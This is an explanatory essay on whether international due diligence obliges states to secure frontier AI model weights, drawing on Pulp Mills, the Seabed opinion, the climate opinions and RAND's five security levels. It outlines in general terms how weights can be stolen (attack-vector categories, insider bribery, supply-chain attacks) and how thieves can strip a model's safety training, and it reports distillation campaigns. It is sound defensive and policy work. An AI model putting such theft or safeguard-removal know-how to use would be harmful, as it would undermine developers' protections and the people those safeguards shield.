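# How much security international due diligence would require for frontier AI model weights

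## What are model weights, and why might a state owe care over them?

Model weights are the numbers, learned through training, that encode what an AI model can do. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Weights are stored as files, and for many of the most capable models, these files belong to a handful of private companies that do not release them publicly. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability are known as frontier developers.

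In international law, due diligence is a state's duty to make adequate efforts to prevent harm, including harm by private parties under its jurisdiction. Tribunals have long applied it, in cases involving warships, a smelter and a mined strait. International courts, above all in the 2010 Pulp Mills judgment and the 2011 Seabed opinion, have treated it as a duty of effort that grows with the risk. If states owe this duty over frontier model weights, someone has to work out how much security it requires.

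### What a thief gets

Most users of a closed model never have access to its weights. They type into an app or send requests through a programming interface, the company's servers run the model, and only the answer comes back. The company can therefore watch for misuse and, when it finds a flaw, fix the model for everyone at once. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the company can do neither.

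According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, limits on content and use are often built into the weights or into layers closely tied to them, so a freshly stolen model may still refuse a dangerous request. Those limits are unlikely to stop a determined thief. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone who holds the weights can train the model further on harmful examples, undo the earlier safety training, or delete code that blocks harmful uses. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data in the first place protects better, because it leaves less for a thief to bring back. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

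The thief also avoids development costs of hundreds of millions of dollars and escapes the pressures that keep a company careful, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, points out that nobody can recall weights once they have left the developer's control.

### Theft, distillation and open release

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a way to obtain a model's abilities without taking its weights. The distiller sends the model a great many questions, as a customer would, and trains its own model on the replies. It gets an imitation and still has to pay for training. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies said six Chinese firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities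 from American models. Developers defend against distillation by spotting suspicious accounts, since securing the servers that hold the weights would not prevent it.

In an open release, the developer chooses to publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. The danger to outsiders is much the same as after a theft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading irreversibly across borders, and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. But a developer that plans to publish can test for the worst misuse beforehand, filter the training data, or hold back a model that looks too dangerous. A thief takes whatever is on the server, possibly including a model the developer had decided not to publish.

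Open release also limits what a duty to prevent theft could sensibly cover. Guarding a model does little for other countries if anyone can download an equally capable one for free. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that is roughly right, the newest weights matter most here. The added danger from each theft shrinks as open models catch up, though a lead of several months may still be enough for an attacker.

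### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. None appears to have come to light between then and early December 2026.

There have been other kinds of intrusion. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the intruder is not believed to have reached any training data or algorithms. Bengio and colleagues also mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting staff to counter foreign spies. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments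 using a scale published by the research institute RAND found both companies inadequately protected against government-backed hackers.

The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and as Kurosaki observes, the system keeps working normally afterwards. A company that notices a theft may also keep it quiet. OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach but not the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no government ties.

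### One theft, two layers of duty

Suppose a developer in country A trains a model much more capable than any open-weight model. Hackers in country B break into the developer's servers, copy the weights and remove the safeguards. A criminal group in B then uses the model to shut down hospital networks in country C. Who has broken which rule?

International law does not generally bind the developer directly. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI-enabled operations below the level of armed force, takes this view of cloud and computing providers, arguing that any duty of due diligence falls on the state, which fulfils it by regulating the firms in proportion to the risk. The developer's duty to secure its servers must therefore come from A's national law, such as a statute or a licence condition. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched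 how such law might develop. Companies would first have to tell their government how they protect weights, the requirements would become stricter as models improved, and an international agency could later harmonise and monitor the national regimes. If the developer in the example ignored such a rule, A's regulator could punish it, but that would do nothing for C.

Under international law, C's complaint is against states, and the easiest one to pursue is B, where the attack began. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, includes an Austrian example of this kind. A state knows of a hacker group on its territory but refuses to investigate when the victim state complains. Austria considers that state to have violated its duty of due diligence.

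The claim against A is harder to make, because A stole nothing and the developer's carelessness is not A's own act. C would have to show that A had no rules on weight security, had weak ones, or failed to enforce good ones. This means either the developer or A can be at fault without the other. If A had demanding rules and enforced them properly, but the developer concealed a violation, the developer is at fault and A probably is not. If A's rules required very little, A may have failed in its duty to C even though the developer obeyed every rule.

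On this reasoning, A's duty is an obligation of conduct, so a court looks at the efforts A made. A doctor has this kind of obligation, since she owes competent treatment whether or not the patient recovers. Under an obligation of result, such as a courier's promise to deliver a parcel by Friday, A would be in breach simply because the weights got out. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, firmly classes due diligence as an obligation of conduct. He relies on the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which wrote that a state must "exert its best possible efforts to minimize the risk" and need not guarantee that no harm occurs.

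The standard of care is the level of precaution against which a court measures a state's conduct. Austria describes it as the care one can reasonably expect from an average "good government" in light of the potential risks, and adds that it may change with new technology or a new assessment of risk. According to Kreuzer, a state is not liable for failing to do what is beyond its economic or technical means, though every state must take certain minimum measures. A country that hosts a frontier developer is likely to be rich and technically able, so it would probably get little relief from this limit on liability.

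### The premise that a duty exists

No treaty in force mentions model weights. The United States controlled exports of advanced weights for a while but rescinded the rule in May 2025, as Kurosaki recounts. Even if it were still in force, a national export rule would create no duty for other countries. The case for a duty therefore has to rest on general international law, and it usually starts with the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had badly damaged British warships, and Albania had given no warning. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

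UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, draws two conditions from the judgment: the state knew of a potential harm, and reasonable action could have prevented or reduced it. Kreuzer reads knowledge to include what the state ought to have known. A government that hosts frontier developers could hardly claim not to know of the general danger to their weights. That general awareness may not be enough, since New Zealand, for one, would require actual knowledge of the malicious activity.

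Albania's case also differs from weight theft because the mines were in Albania's own waters, whereas in the example the attack on C starts in B and the company in A is itself a victim. The Alabama award of 1872, which Kreuzer treats as the first instance of the rule, is a closer parallel. Arbitrators held Britain responsible for failing to detain ships in British yards that later attacked merchant vessels in the American Civil War. Like stolen weights, the ships left the country where they were built and did their damage elsewhere. But Britain's duty arose under the special law of neutrality, and nobody had stolen the ships.

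More depends on when the duty begins. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but unofficial restatement by independent experts, limits the duty to prevent harmful cyber operations to stopping those under way or imminent. Norway likewise sees no general obligation to prevent them. On that reading, a duty over weights would require almost nothing, since the weights are gone long before anyone attacks C. Kreuzer rejects the narrow view. The Court faulted Albania for attempting nothing before the disaster, and in the Trail Smelter case of 1941, about fumes drifting from Canada into the United States, the tribunal ordered controls on the smelter to prevent future damage. Ireland takes a position in between, accepting a preventive duty where a state is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend harmful cyber activity. That wording would suit B better than A. Kreuzer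 seems to have the better argument, at least for a known danger with a fixed location.

States also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace at all. France calls it a customary obligation and the Netherlands an obligation in its own right; Germany, Japan and the African Union also count it as binding. They reason that a state with exclusive control over its territory must answer for what it lets happen there, online as much as offline. Estonia also argues that without such a duty, injured states would be defenceless when they cannot prove who attacked them.

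On the other side, the United Kingdom says that a UN expert group framed due diligence as a voluntary norm in 2015, which suggests that state practice does not yet support a binding rule. The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, says it has not found the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general obligation, though it accepts that a state must take reasonable steps once notified of harmful activity from its territory. Israel objects to borrowing from environmental law because states typically control or oversee polluting plants, while cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised.

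Israel's objection is weaker for model weights than for cyberspace at large. According to Belfield, only five to ten very large companies matter for frontier AI, and their data centres are huge and visible. A regulator can oversee these much as it oversees power plants.

Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, find a patchwork of existing protective duties that apply without any special cyber rule, and they reject the all-or-nothing terms of the debate. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. According to UNIDIR, the Commission's Special Rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged in her first report in April 2026 that the concept's legal character is unclear.

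A government that denies the duty need not consider what it requires. But if the duty exists, includes prevention, and covers privately held weights, the remaining dispute is over how much a state must do.

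## How much care did Pulp Mills and the Seabed opinion say states owe?

The modern account of how much care a state owes comes largely from Pulp Mills, a case about mills on a river, and the Seabed opinion, which dealt with mining the ocean floor. In both, the judges had to decide how far a government is responsible for what private companies do. The same question arises for a government that hosts a frontier AI developer.

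### Two mills on a shared river

The River Uruguay separates Argentina from Uruguay. A 1975 treaty requires each country to tell a joint river commission about planned works that might significantly harm the other. In 2003 and 2005 Uruguay issued initial permits for two pulp mills near Fray Bentos without giving the commission the information it had asked for. Argentina sued in 2006. A Spanish company later dropped its plan for one mill, and a Finnish company built the other, which has been running since November 2007.

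In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duties under its treaty with Argentina to inform the river commission, notify Argentina and negotiate before authorising the mills. The Court found too little evidence that the working mill had polluted the river in breach of the treaty, and it declined to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill.

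The Court rejected Argentina's argument that the treaty's articles on pollution and ecological balance imposed obligations of result. In paragraph 187, it classed the duty to make and enforce rules as an obligation of conduct. Each country therefore owed due diligence, which in the Court's view includes monitoring private operators once the rules are in place.

In paragraph 101 of Pulp Mills, the Court said a state's general duty of prevention requires it to use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. At a minimum, under paragraph 204, a state planning works that could affect the river must assess their likely effects, though general international law does not specify what the assessment must contain. For model weights, the nearest equivalent to skipping that assessment might be a government letting a company train a highly capable model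 when nobody has examined how easily a thief could copy it.

Argentina lost its pollution claim mainly because it lacked proof. It had argued that a precautionary approach should oblige Uruguay to show that the mill was harmless. The Court replied in paragraph 164 that precaution may help in interpreting the treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof. It did expect the defending state to cooperate by handing over relevant evidence it held. The burden of proof would be a serious obstacle for country C in the earlier example, whose hospitals are attacked with a stolen model, because the developer and country A would hold nearly all the evidence about the developer's security.

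### A small island sponsors a seabed miner

The second decision came from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). No single country owns the minerals on the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls "the Area". To explore for them, a private company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a state party to the Convention.

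In 2008 the Pacific island of Nauru sponsored the company Nauru Ocean Resources. Nauru had 21 square kilometres of land, fewer than 10,000 people and a gross domestic product of $34 million (Freestone 2011, *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*). Its government worried that an accident at sea could cost more than the country had, so it proposed that the Authority ask the Chamber how far a sponsor's liability went. The Authority's council replaced Nauru's questions with three more general ones.

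ITLOS was unanimous in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), which lawyers usually call the Seabed opinion. The opinion is advisory, so it binds nobody, but later judges have quoted it at length.

The Convention gives sponsors a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors follow the rules. The Chamber held in paragraph 110 that this requires a sponsor "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", but not to achieve compliance in every case. In support, it cited paragraph 187 of Pulp Mills and noted that the French and Spanish texts of the Convention use *veiller à* and *velar*, verbs that suggest watching over something rather than guaranteeing it.

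The phrases in paragraph 110 do not all set the same standard. "Adequate means" only have to be sufficient, while "to do the utmost" suggests doing everything possible. In paragraph 120 the Chamber settled on measures that are "reasonably appropriate", a phrase from the Convention clause that frees a sponsoring state from liability if it has taken such measures. The state therefore has to try hard, but the Chamber does not seem to have expected every conceivable precaution. Keeping a model on machines with no outside connection would protect its weights very well, but it would also prevent the company from selling access over the internet. Under the Chamber's wording, a state would probably not have to require such isolation for every model.

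In paragraph 112, on the contractor's own failures, the Chamber thought it unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but equally unsatisfactory to rely only on the rule that a state is not responsible for private conduct. A sponsoring state is therefore liable for its own failure to do enough. Country A likewise could not defend itself merely by saying that security was the company's responsibility.

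The Chamber also noted that the Convention makes a sponsor liable only if damage follows. This differs from customary law (the unwritten law that grows out of state practice), under which a state may be liable for breaking an obligation even if no material damage results. Under customary law, C might therefore be able to complain about A's lax rules before anyone had used the stolen model against it, though the Chamber was not considering such a case.

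### Why the required care changes

In paragraph 117 the Chamber called due diligence a "variable concept". One reason is that measures that were diligent enough at one time may fall short later because of new scientific or technological findings.

The Authority's older rules, on mineral nodules, required contractors to use the "best technology" available to them. Its newer rules, on sulphide deposits, required "best environmental practices". The Chamber took the newer wording as a sign that states had become convinced that a higher standard was needed, and it said the older rules should normally be read in that light. A sponsoring state could therefore fall short of the standard even if nobody had amended the rules that applied to its contractor.

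The standard of care also depends on risk, and the Chamber said it has to be "more severe for the riskier activities". Prospecting for minerals, it observed, is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than mining it. Different minerals may also call for different levels of care.

For model weights, the care a state owes would then depend on the model. A state could reasonably require little security for a small research model, or for one no more capable than those anyone can download. It would have to require more when a developer trains a model well ahead of the open ones, and more again if attackers found a new way into data centres. The Chamber ranked the stages of mining by risk, but it didn't measure the risk of any stage or explain how much extra care each step should bring.

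### Ignoring a plausible risk

Under the precautionary approach, scientific uncertainty does not excuse ignoring plausible signs of serious risk. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration is not binding, but the Authority's regulations had made the approach binding for seabed exploration, so the Chamber could have relied on those regulations alone.

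In paragraph 131 the Chamber went further and held that precaution is an integral part of a sponsoring state's general obligation of due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply. The duty applies when the evidence about possible harm is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregards those indications fails to meet its due diligence obligation. The Chamber found the same link implicit in a 1999 order on southern bluefin tuna, in which the Tribunal had called for prudence and caution when scientists were uncertain how to conserve the stock. The Chamber also saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law.

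If a similar rule applies to weights, a government cannot justify doing nothing because nobody has confirmed a theft, or because experts disagree about how much damage a stolen model could do. It has to look into the danger. But paragraph 131 is about disregarding risks, so a government that studied the danger seriously and chose modest measures would be much harder to fault under it. Principle 15 also refers only to cost-effective measures, taken by states according to their capabilities. Freestone calls this wording equivocal and mentions reports that the United States introduced it at Rio.

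Precaution also bears on the dispute over what a state must know before it has to act. Some governments insist on actual knowledge of malicious activity, and can cite the word "knowingly" in the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949. Ridings, in *La diligence due en droit international*, the 2024 outline for the International Law Commission's present project on due diligence, notes that "knowingly" appears in the English text of the judgment but has no equivalent in the French. This discrepancy does not settle the dispute, but it makes the word weak support for requiring actual knowledge.

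### Equal duties and unequal means

Nauru's case raised the question of whether a poor sponsoring state should owe less than a rich one. The Chamber held in paragraph 158 that the general duties and liability of sponsoring states apply equally to all of them. Otherwise, it reasoned in paragraph 159, companies from rich countries might set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter controls. The Chamber feared the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", a phrase that Freestone compares to the flags of convenience under which shipowners register their vessels.

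AI companies could do something similar, for instance by storing weights in a country with lax security requirements. The case for equal duties may be even stronger for weights than for seabed mining, because a thief needs only one copy. Strict protection in one country achieves little if the company keeps another copy in a badly guarded data centre elsewhere.

The Chamber said that the precautionary approach may demand more of developed states, because Principle 15 refers to states' capabilities (paragraph 161). The standard depends on the scientific knowledge and technical capability a state has in the relevant field (paragraph 162). A government with its own signals intelligence agency would struggle to claim that it didn't know how skilled hackers work. A rich country with little expertise in computer security might have a slightly better excuse, at least at first. The Chamber made no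 such allowance for the duty to follow best environmental practices.

These passages do not fit together perfectly. If precaution is part of general due diligence, and precaution varies with capability, then general due diligence would seem to vary too. One way to reconcile the passages, which the Chamber did not spell out, is that every host owes the same basic care and more capable hosts owe additional precaution.

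### Article 3 of the International Law Commission

To explain how much effort states owe, the Chamber also drew on the Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Under article 3, the state where an activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. The Commission states in paragraph 7 of its commentary on this article that a state must make its best efforts but need not guarantee that harm is prevented. A government could therefore not excuse weak rules on weights by arguing that a determined intelligence service would get in anyway.

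The articles cover less than their wording suggests. Ridings recounts that Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's first rapporteur on the subject, meant to cover every activity on a state's territory that causes harm abroad. The Commission instead confined the work to the physical environment. Copying a file does not harm the physical environment, so article 3 applies to stolen weights only by analogy.

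The new project could fill some of this gap. Ridings's outline lists AI development among the new areas of international law where due diligence is relevant, but she does not say what due diligence would require there. The International Law Commission's guide to the project's status, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), lists one report by the rapporteur and lists the final outcome as work in progress.

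### The climate opinions and the "stringent" standard

Some years after the Seabed opinion, a commission of small island states asked the full Tribunal what the Law of the Sea Convention requires of states whose greenhouse gases damage the oceans. ITLOS (2024) answered that states must make their best efforts to prevent, reduce and control this pollution, and repeated the Chamber's words about conduct and result. It considered due diligence particularly relevant where private parties carry out most of the activity, as they do with emissions and frontier AI.

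The Tribunal then explained in paragraph 239 that the standard of diligence depends on risk, meaning both how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. The standard also depends on scientific and technological information, relevant international rules and standards, and urgency. In paragraph 241 the Tribunal applied this to emissions. The best available science indicated a high risk in both foreseeability and severity, and scientists broadly agreed that warming above 1.5°C would have severe consequences for the sea, so the standard had to be "stringent".

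Some participants in the proceedings had argued that best efforts were too weak a test for climate change and that the law should demand substantially more. The Tribunal kept the best-efforts test but raised the level of effort it requires. It also gave capability a larger role than the Chamber had, because the article it was interpreting refers to "the best practicable means at their disposal" and to states' capabilities. States with greater means must do more, but poorer states may not use their lack of means to postpone action unduly.

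The International Court of Justice took up the same subject in its climate opinion of July 2025. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025), a talk by the Commission's rapporteur to the legal advisers of the Council of Europe, summarises the opinion. The content of due diligence depends on a state's circumstances and can evolve, but judges should determine it objectively. A state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by private actors. Like the Tribunal, the Court called the standard stringent. In its own climate opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights used the words "heightened" and "enhanced".

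In paragraph 175 of the opinion, the Court also treated the distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result as less strict. It observed that some obligations have features of both, and that neither type is automatically more onerous. A government would therefore gain little by describing its duty over model weights as "only" one of conduct.

The two courts emphasize precaution differently. In the Seabed opinion, the Tribunal held that states must apply the precautionary approach when scientific certainty is lacking, and that the danger of serious and irreversible damage makes this even more necessary. In Pulp Mills, the Court treated precaution as a guiding principle for interpreting other rules. The Tribunal's version would matter more for model weights, because so much about their danger is uncertain.

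Subedi (2025), in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states*, writes that the Court appears to have raised due diligence from a relatively soft principle to a powerful standard. That may be right about its status, but what the standard requires is less clear. Ridings complains that neither court explained what a stringent standard requires that a lower one does not. Cheigh (2024) had already made the same criticism of the Tribunal in *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*.

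Under the test for stringency, the theft of weights would more easily qualify as foreseeable than as severe. Developers are hiring former intelligence staff because they expect foreign spies to try to steal weights, so a government could hardly call a successful theft unforeseeable. On severity, the Tribunal could rely on an intergovernmental scientific panel, which had concluded with "very high confidence" that risks and losses grow with every increment of warming. Experts on AI agree much less about how much harm a criminal group could do with a stolen model, and the answer changes with each generation of models.

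Precaution obliges a state to act on a plausible but unproven danger. But the Tribunal based its stringent standard on evidence that the risk was in fact high. Plausible but disputed warnings about stolen weights might therefore be enough to require action, but not stringent care. Good evidence that a particular model could help someone cause mass casualties would be enough to require both.

### How far the reasoning carries over

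Most of this case law interprets particular treaties. The Seabed Chamber was explaining the words "responsibility to ensure" in a system where a state chooses to sponsor a company and an international authority signs the contract. No such treaty exists for AI. Even the passage on precaution in paragraph 131 refers to the general obligation of *sponsoring* states, so it is narrower than it may look when quoted.

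Still, the Chamber also looked beyond the treaty for the content of the duty, relying on Pulp Mills, which concerned a different treaty, and on the Commission's articles, which are not a treaty. The Tribunal later applied the same formula to another article of the Convention. In Pulp Mills, the Court traced the customary principle of prevention to the diligence that every state owes in its own territory. This repeated borrowing suggests that judges see a common standard of effort behind the different texts. It gives weaker support for details such as the exemption from liability, which the Chamber found in the Convention's wording.

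A bigger difficulty is that nearly all the modern work on due diligence concerns the environment. A pulp mill's pollution results from its operator's own conduct, whereas a developer whose weights are stolen is the victim of a crime. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, warned fellow members of the Commission against treating environmental law as a template for everything else. He said some elements may be too specific to one field to generalise.

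Due diligence is older than environmental law, however. Ridings notes that tribunals in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries applied it to neutrality and to the protection of foreigners and consuls. Tehran Hostages, which UNIDIR includes in its history of due diligence, is closer to weight theft because it involved a duty to guard a target against intruders. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the United States embassy against private attackers, because Iran knew of the danger and was able to act. But the embassy belonged to the state that complained, and embassies have special protection by treaty.

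The judges' reasoning in environmental cases may matter more than the subject of those cases. In Pulp Mills the Court quoted an earlier judgment where it had called for vigilance and prevention because environmental damage is often irreversible and reparation has limits. That reasoning fits weights closely, since nobody can recall them after a theft and money would be a poor remedy for what someone later did with them. Oyarzábal suggests a workable division in which a broad rule against allowing harm to other states is the foundation, the prevention principle and its impact assessments belong to environmental law, and due diligence is the standard for judging effort. Under that division, the idea that care rises with risk could apply to weights, but a formal duty of impact assessment would need a separate argument.

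States' discussions of due diligence in cyberspace provide some evidence against a demanding standard. According to UNIDIR, a UN group of government experts wrote in 2021 that states will take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps against wrongful activity from their territory, and it imposed no duty to monitor everything. Taking "feasible" steps is much less demanding than doing "the utmost". But the experts were considering harmful traffic anywhere on a country's networks, which a government could find only by watching a great many innocent people. Inspecting the security of a handful of large companies is far less intrusive, so a state can reasonably be asked to do more of it.

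Some scholars deny that due diligence is a general principle. They see it as a standard attached to particular obligations, each of which sets its own level. The Commission gave them some support in 2001, when it completed its articles on state responsibility and described due diligence as varying with the context and the underlying rule. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, set up a study group to find out whether different fields of international law share an understanding of the concept (French and Stephens, 2014, *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*). Oyarzábal says the group ended because it lacked a workable method. Ridings leaves open whether the 2025 climate opinion made it possible to recognize a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests.

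The dispute matters less if one already accepts that states owe a duty over weights. Because the standard attaches to obligations, it can attach to this one, and a court would then have to decide how strict it should be. The sceptics' argument still means the court could not simply borrow the word "stringent" from the climate cases. It would have to show that the risk from stolen weights justifies a stringent standard.

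Even then, the court would need a standard to measure security against. The Seabed Chamber said the Convention gives few indications of what an impact assessment must cover, so it turned to the Authority's regulations and recommendations for detail. For the River Uruguay, the joint commission had written water quality standards. No treaty body has written anything comparable for model weights, and the most detailed descriptions of how to protect them come from researchers, who have no power to bind a state.

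## What do the published security levels for model weights require?

The best-known of these descriptions is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest class of attacker that a system at that level should probably stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. Companies and other researchers have since adopted the levels and often use them to describe how well a developer guards its weights.

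The report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights that someone has reason to protect, so it excludes openly released models. RAND chose weights partly because they are easier to guard than other things a developer might lose. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a large unauthorised copy is easier to notice, and most users never need to read the whole file. By contrast, a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

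RAND also notes that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably once, or perhaps twice, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. These were leaks rather than confirmed break-ins, so they are consistent with Bengio and colleagues' finding that nobody has publicly documented a theft. But a duty that covers leakage as well as theft would have to account for them.

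### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that would bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (for example, by picking up signals that equipment gives off), physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

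RAND listed an attack method if it found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that had no public evidence. Some of the methods are cheap. For instance, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Each category can offer a separate route to the weights, so a company cannot make up for weakness in one by spending more on another. Excellent software security does little to stop a bribed engineer who has access to the files. An attacker can also steal the weights from a forgotten copy on a badly protected server, even if every other copy is well protected.

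### Attackers and levels

RAND then sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the skill, staff, time and money behind them. The classes describe operations, so the same group can fall into more than one. A capable hacker group's untargeted attacks count as OC2, but a months-long operation against one company may count as OC3. An intelligence agency may run many OC4 operations and reserve OC5 for a few targets. A government that wants to know whether a developer is safe from a particular country therefore has to ask how much effort that country would put into attacking it.

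The table below gives RAND's levels, the attackers each level should stop, and some of the measures RAND adds at each level. Every level includes all the measures from the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, uses the same five attacker classes.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Staff, time and budget of the attack | Typical measures added |
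|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise; several days; up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls and logs, fairly regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | OC2: professional but opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
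| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million. Insiders have fewer resources but much more access | Central storage, interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | OC4: most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from various professions; a year; up to $10 million; state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on data output, encryption of weights in use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
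| SL5 | OC5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; years; up to $1 billion; state infrastructure built over decades | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, only extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

An attacker's maximum budget rises unevenly between classes, tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND treats the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so many real operations will fall between two of them.

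A company can meet much of SL1 by using modern cloud services with sensible settings. RAND advises against a company building its own security tools at this stage, because they are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them. At SL2, the company applies ordinary good practice everywhere and looks for blind spots. It must also keep the copies of its weights on a limited number of monitored systems, since many later protections depend on knowing where the copies are. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

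SL3 is based on the assumption that an attacker has unexpected access, perhaps by working at the company. The company reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and makes them work through software that lets them use the model but makes it hard to copy. It hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives that team the designs and code. RAND wants the company to secure the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

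At SL4, security begins to take priority over convenience. The company can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so it builds the limits into specialised hardware. It also adopts confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it. The security team needs people with experience of intelligence agencies, and it needs the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want.

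SL5 requires the company to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, except where it needs them to serve customers. Even staff with approved access must be unable to carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Some of these lists incorporate American government rules. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 (a standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information) or an equivalent. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, a standard for government cloud services, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. A government outside the United States could still use the levels, but would have to work out which of its own rules correspond to the American ones.

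### A level is a claim about the outcome

To draw up the lists, RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker. The score represents the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. RAND then placed the defence against each method at the lowest level where the corresponding attackers scored above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs the defences against them only if it wants to stop state agencies. Finally, RAND adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation, for example to add backup layers in case a control failed.

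A system is at SL3 if it can probably stop OC3 attacks, whether or not it meets every item on RAND's SL3 list. The list is RAND's estimate of the least a company would have to do to reach that level. RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects to correct them.

A company could therefore implement everything on the SL3 list and still fall short of SL3, for instance if someone left an extra copy of the weights on an old machine. Another company might reach SL3 with a somewhat different set of measures. Because the scores reflect what attackers could do in 2024, a company that changed nothing could slip to a lower level as attackers improved. This makes a duty of effort harder to apply, because an inspector can check whether a control is in place but can only estimate whether the whole system would stop a given attacker.

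RAND still wrote lists because it worries that, where a failure would harm society, companies left to set their own requirements will reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security means. General frameworks, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, and RAND accepts this where a company mainly risks its own money. A shared list at least lets outsiders see when a company falls consistently short of what experts expect.

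None of the security levels requires a guarantee that the system will stop the relevant attacks. SL1 and SL3 describe systems that can "likely" stop them, and SL2 and SL4 describe systems that can "likely" stop most of them. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, since the system only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

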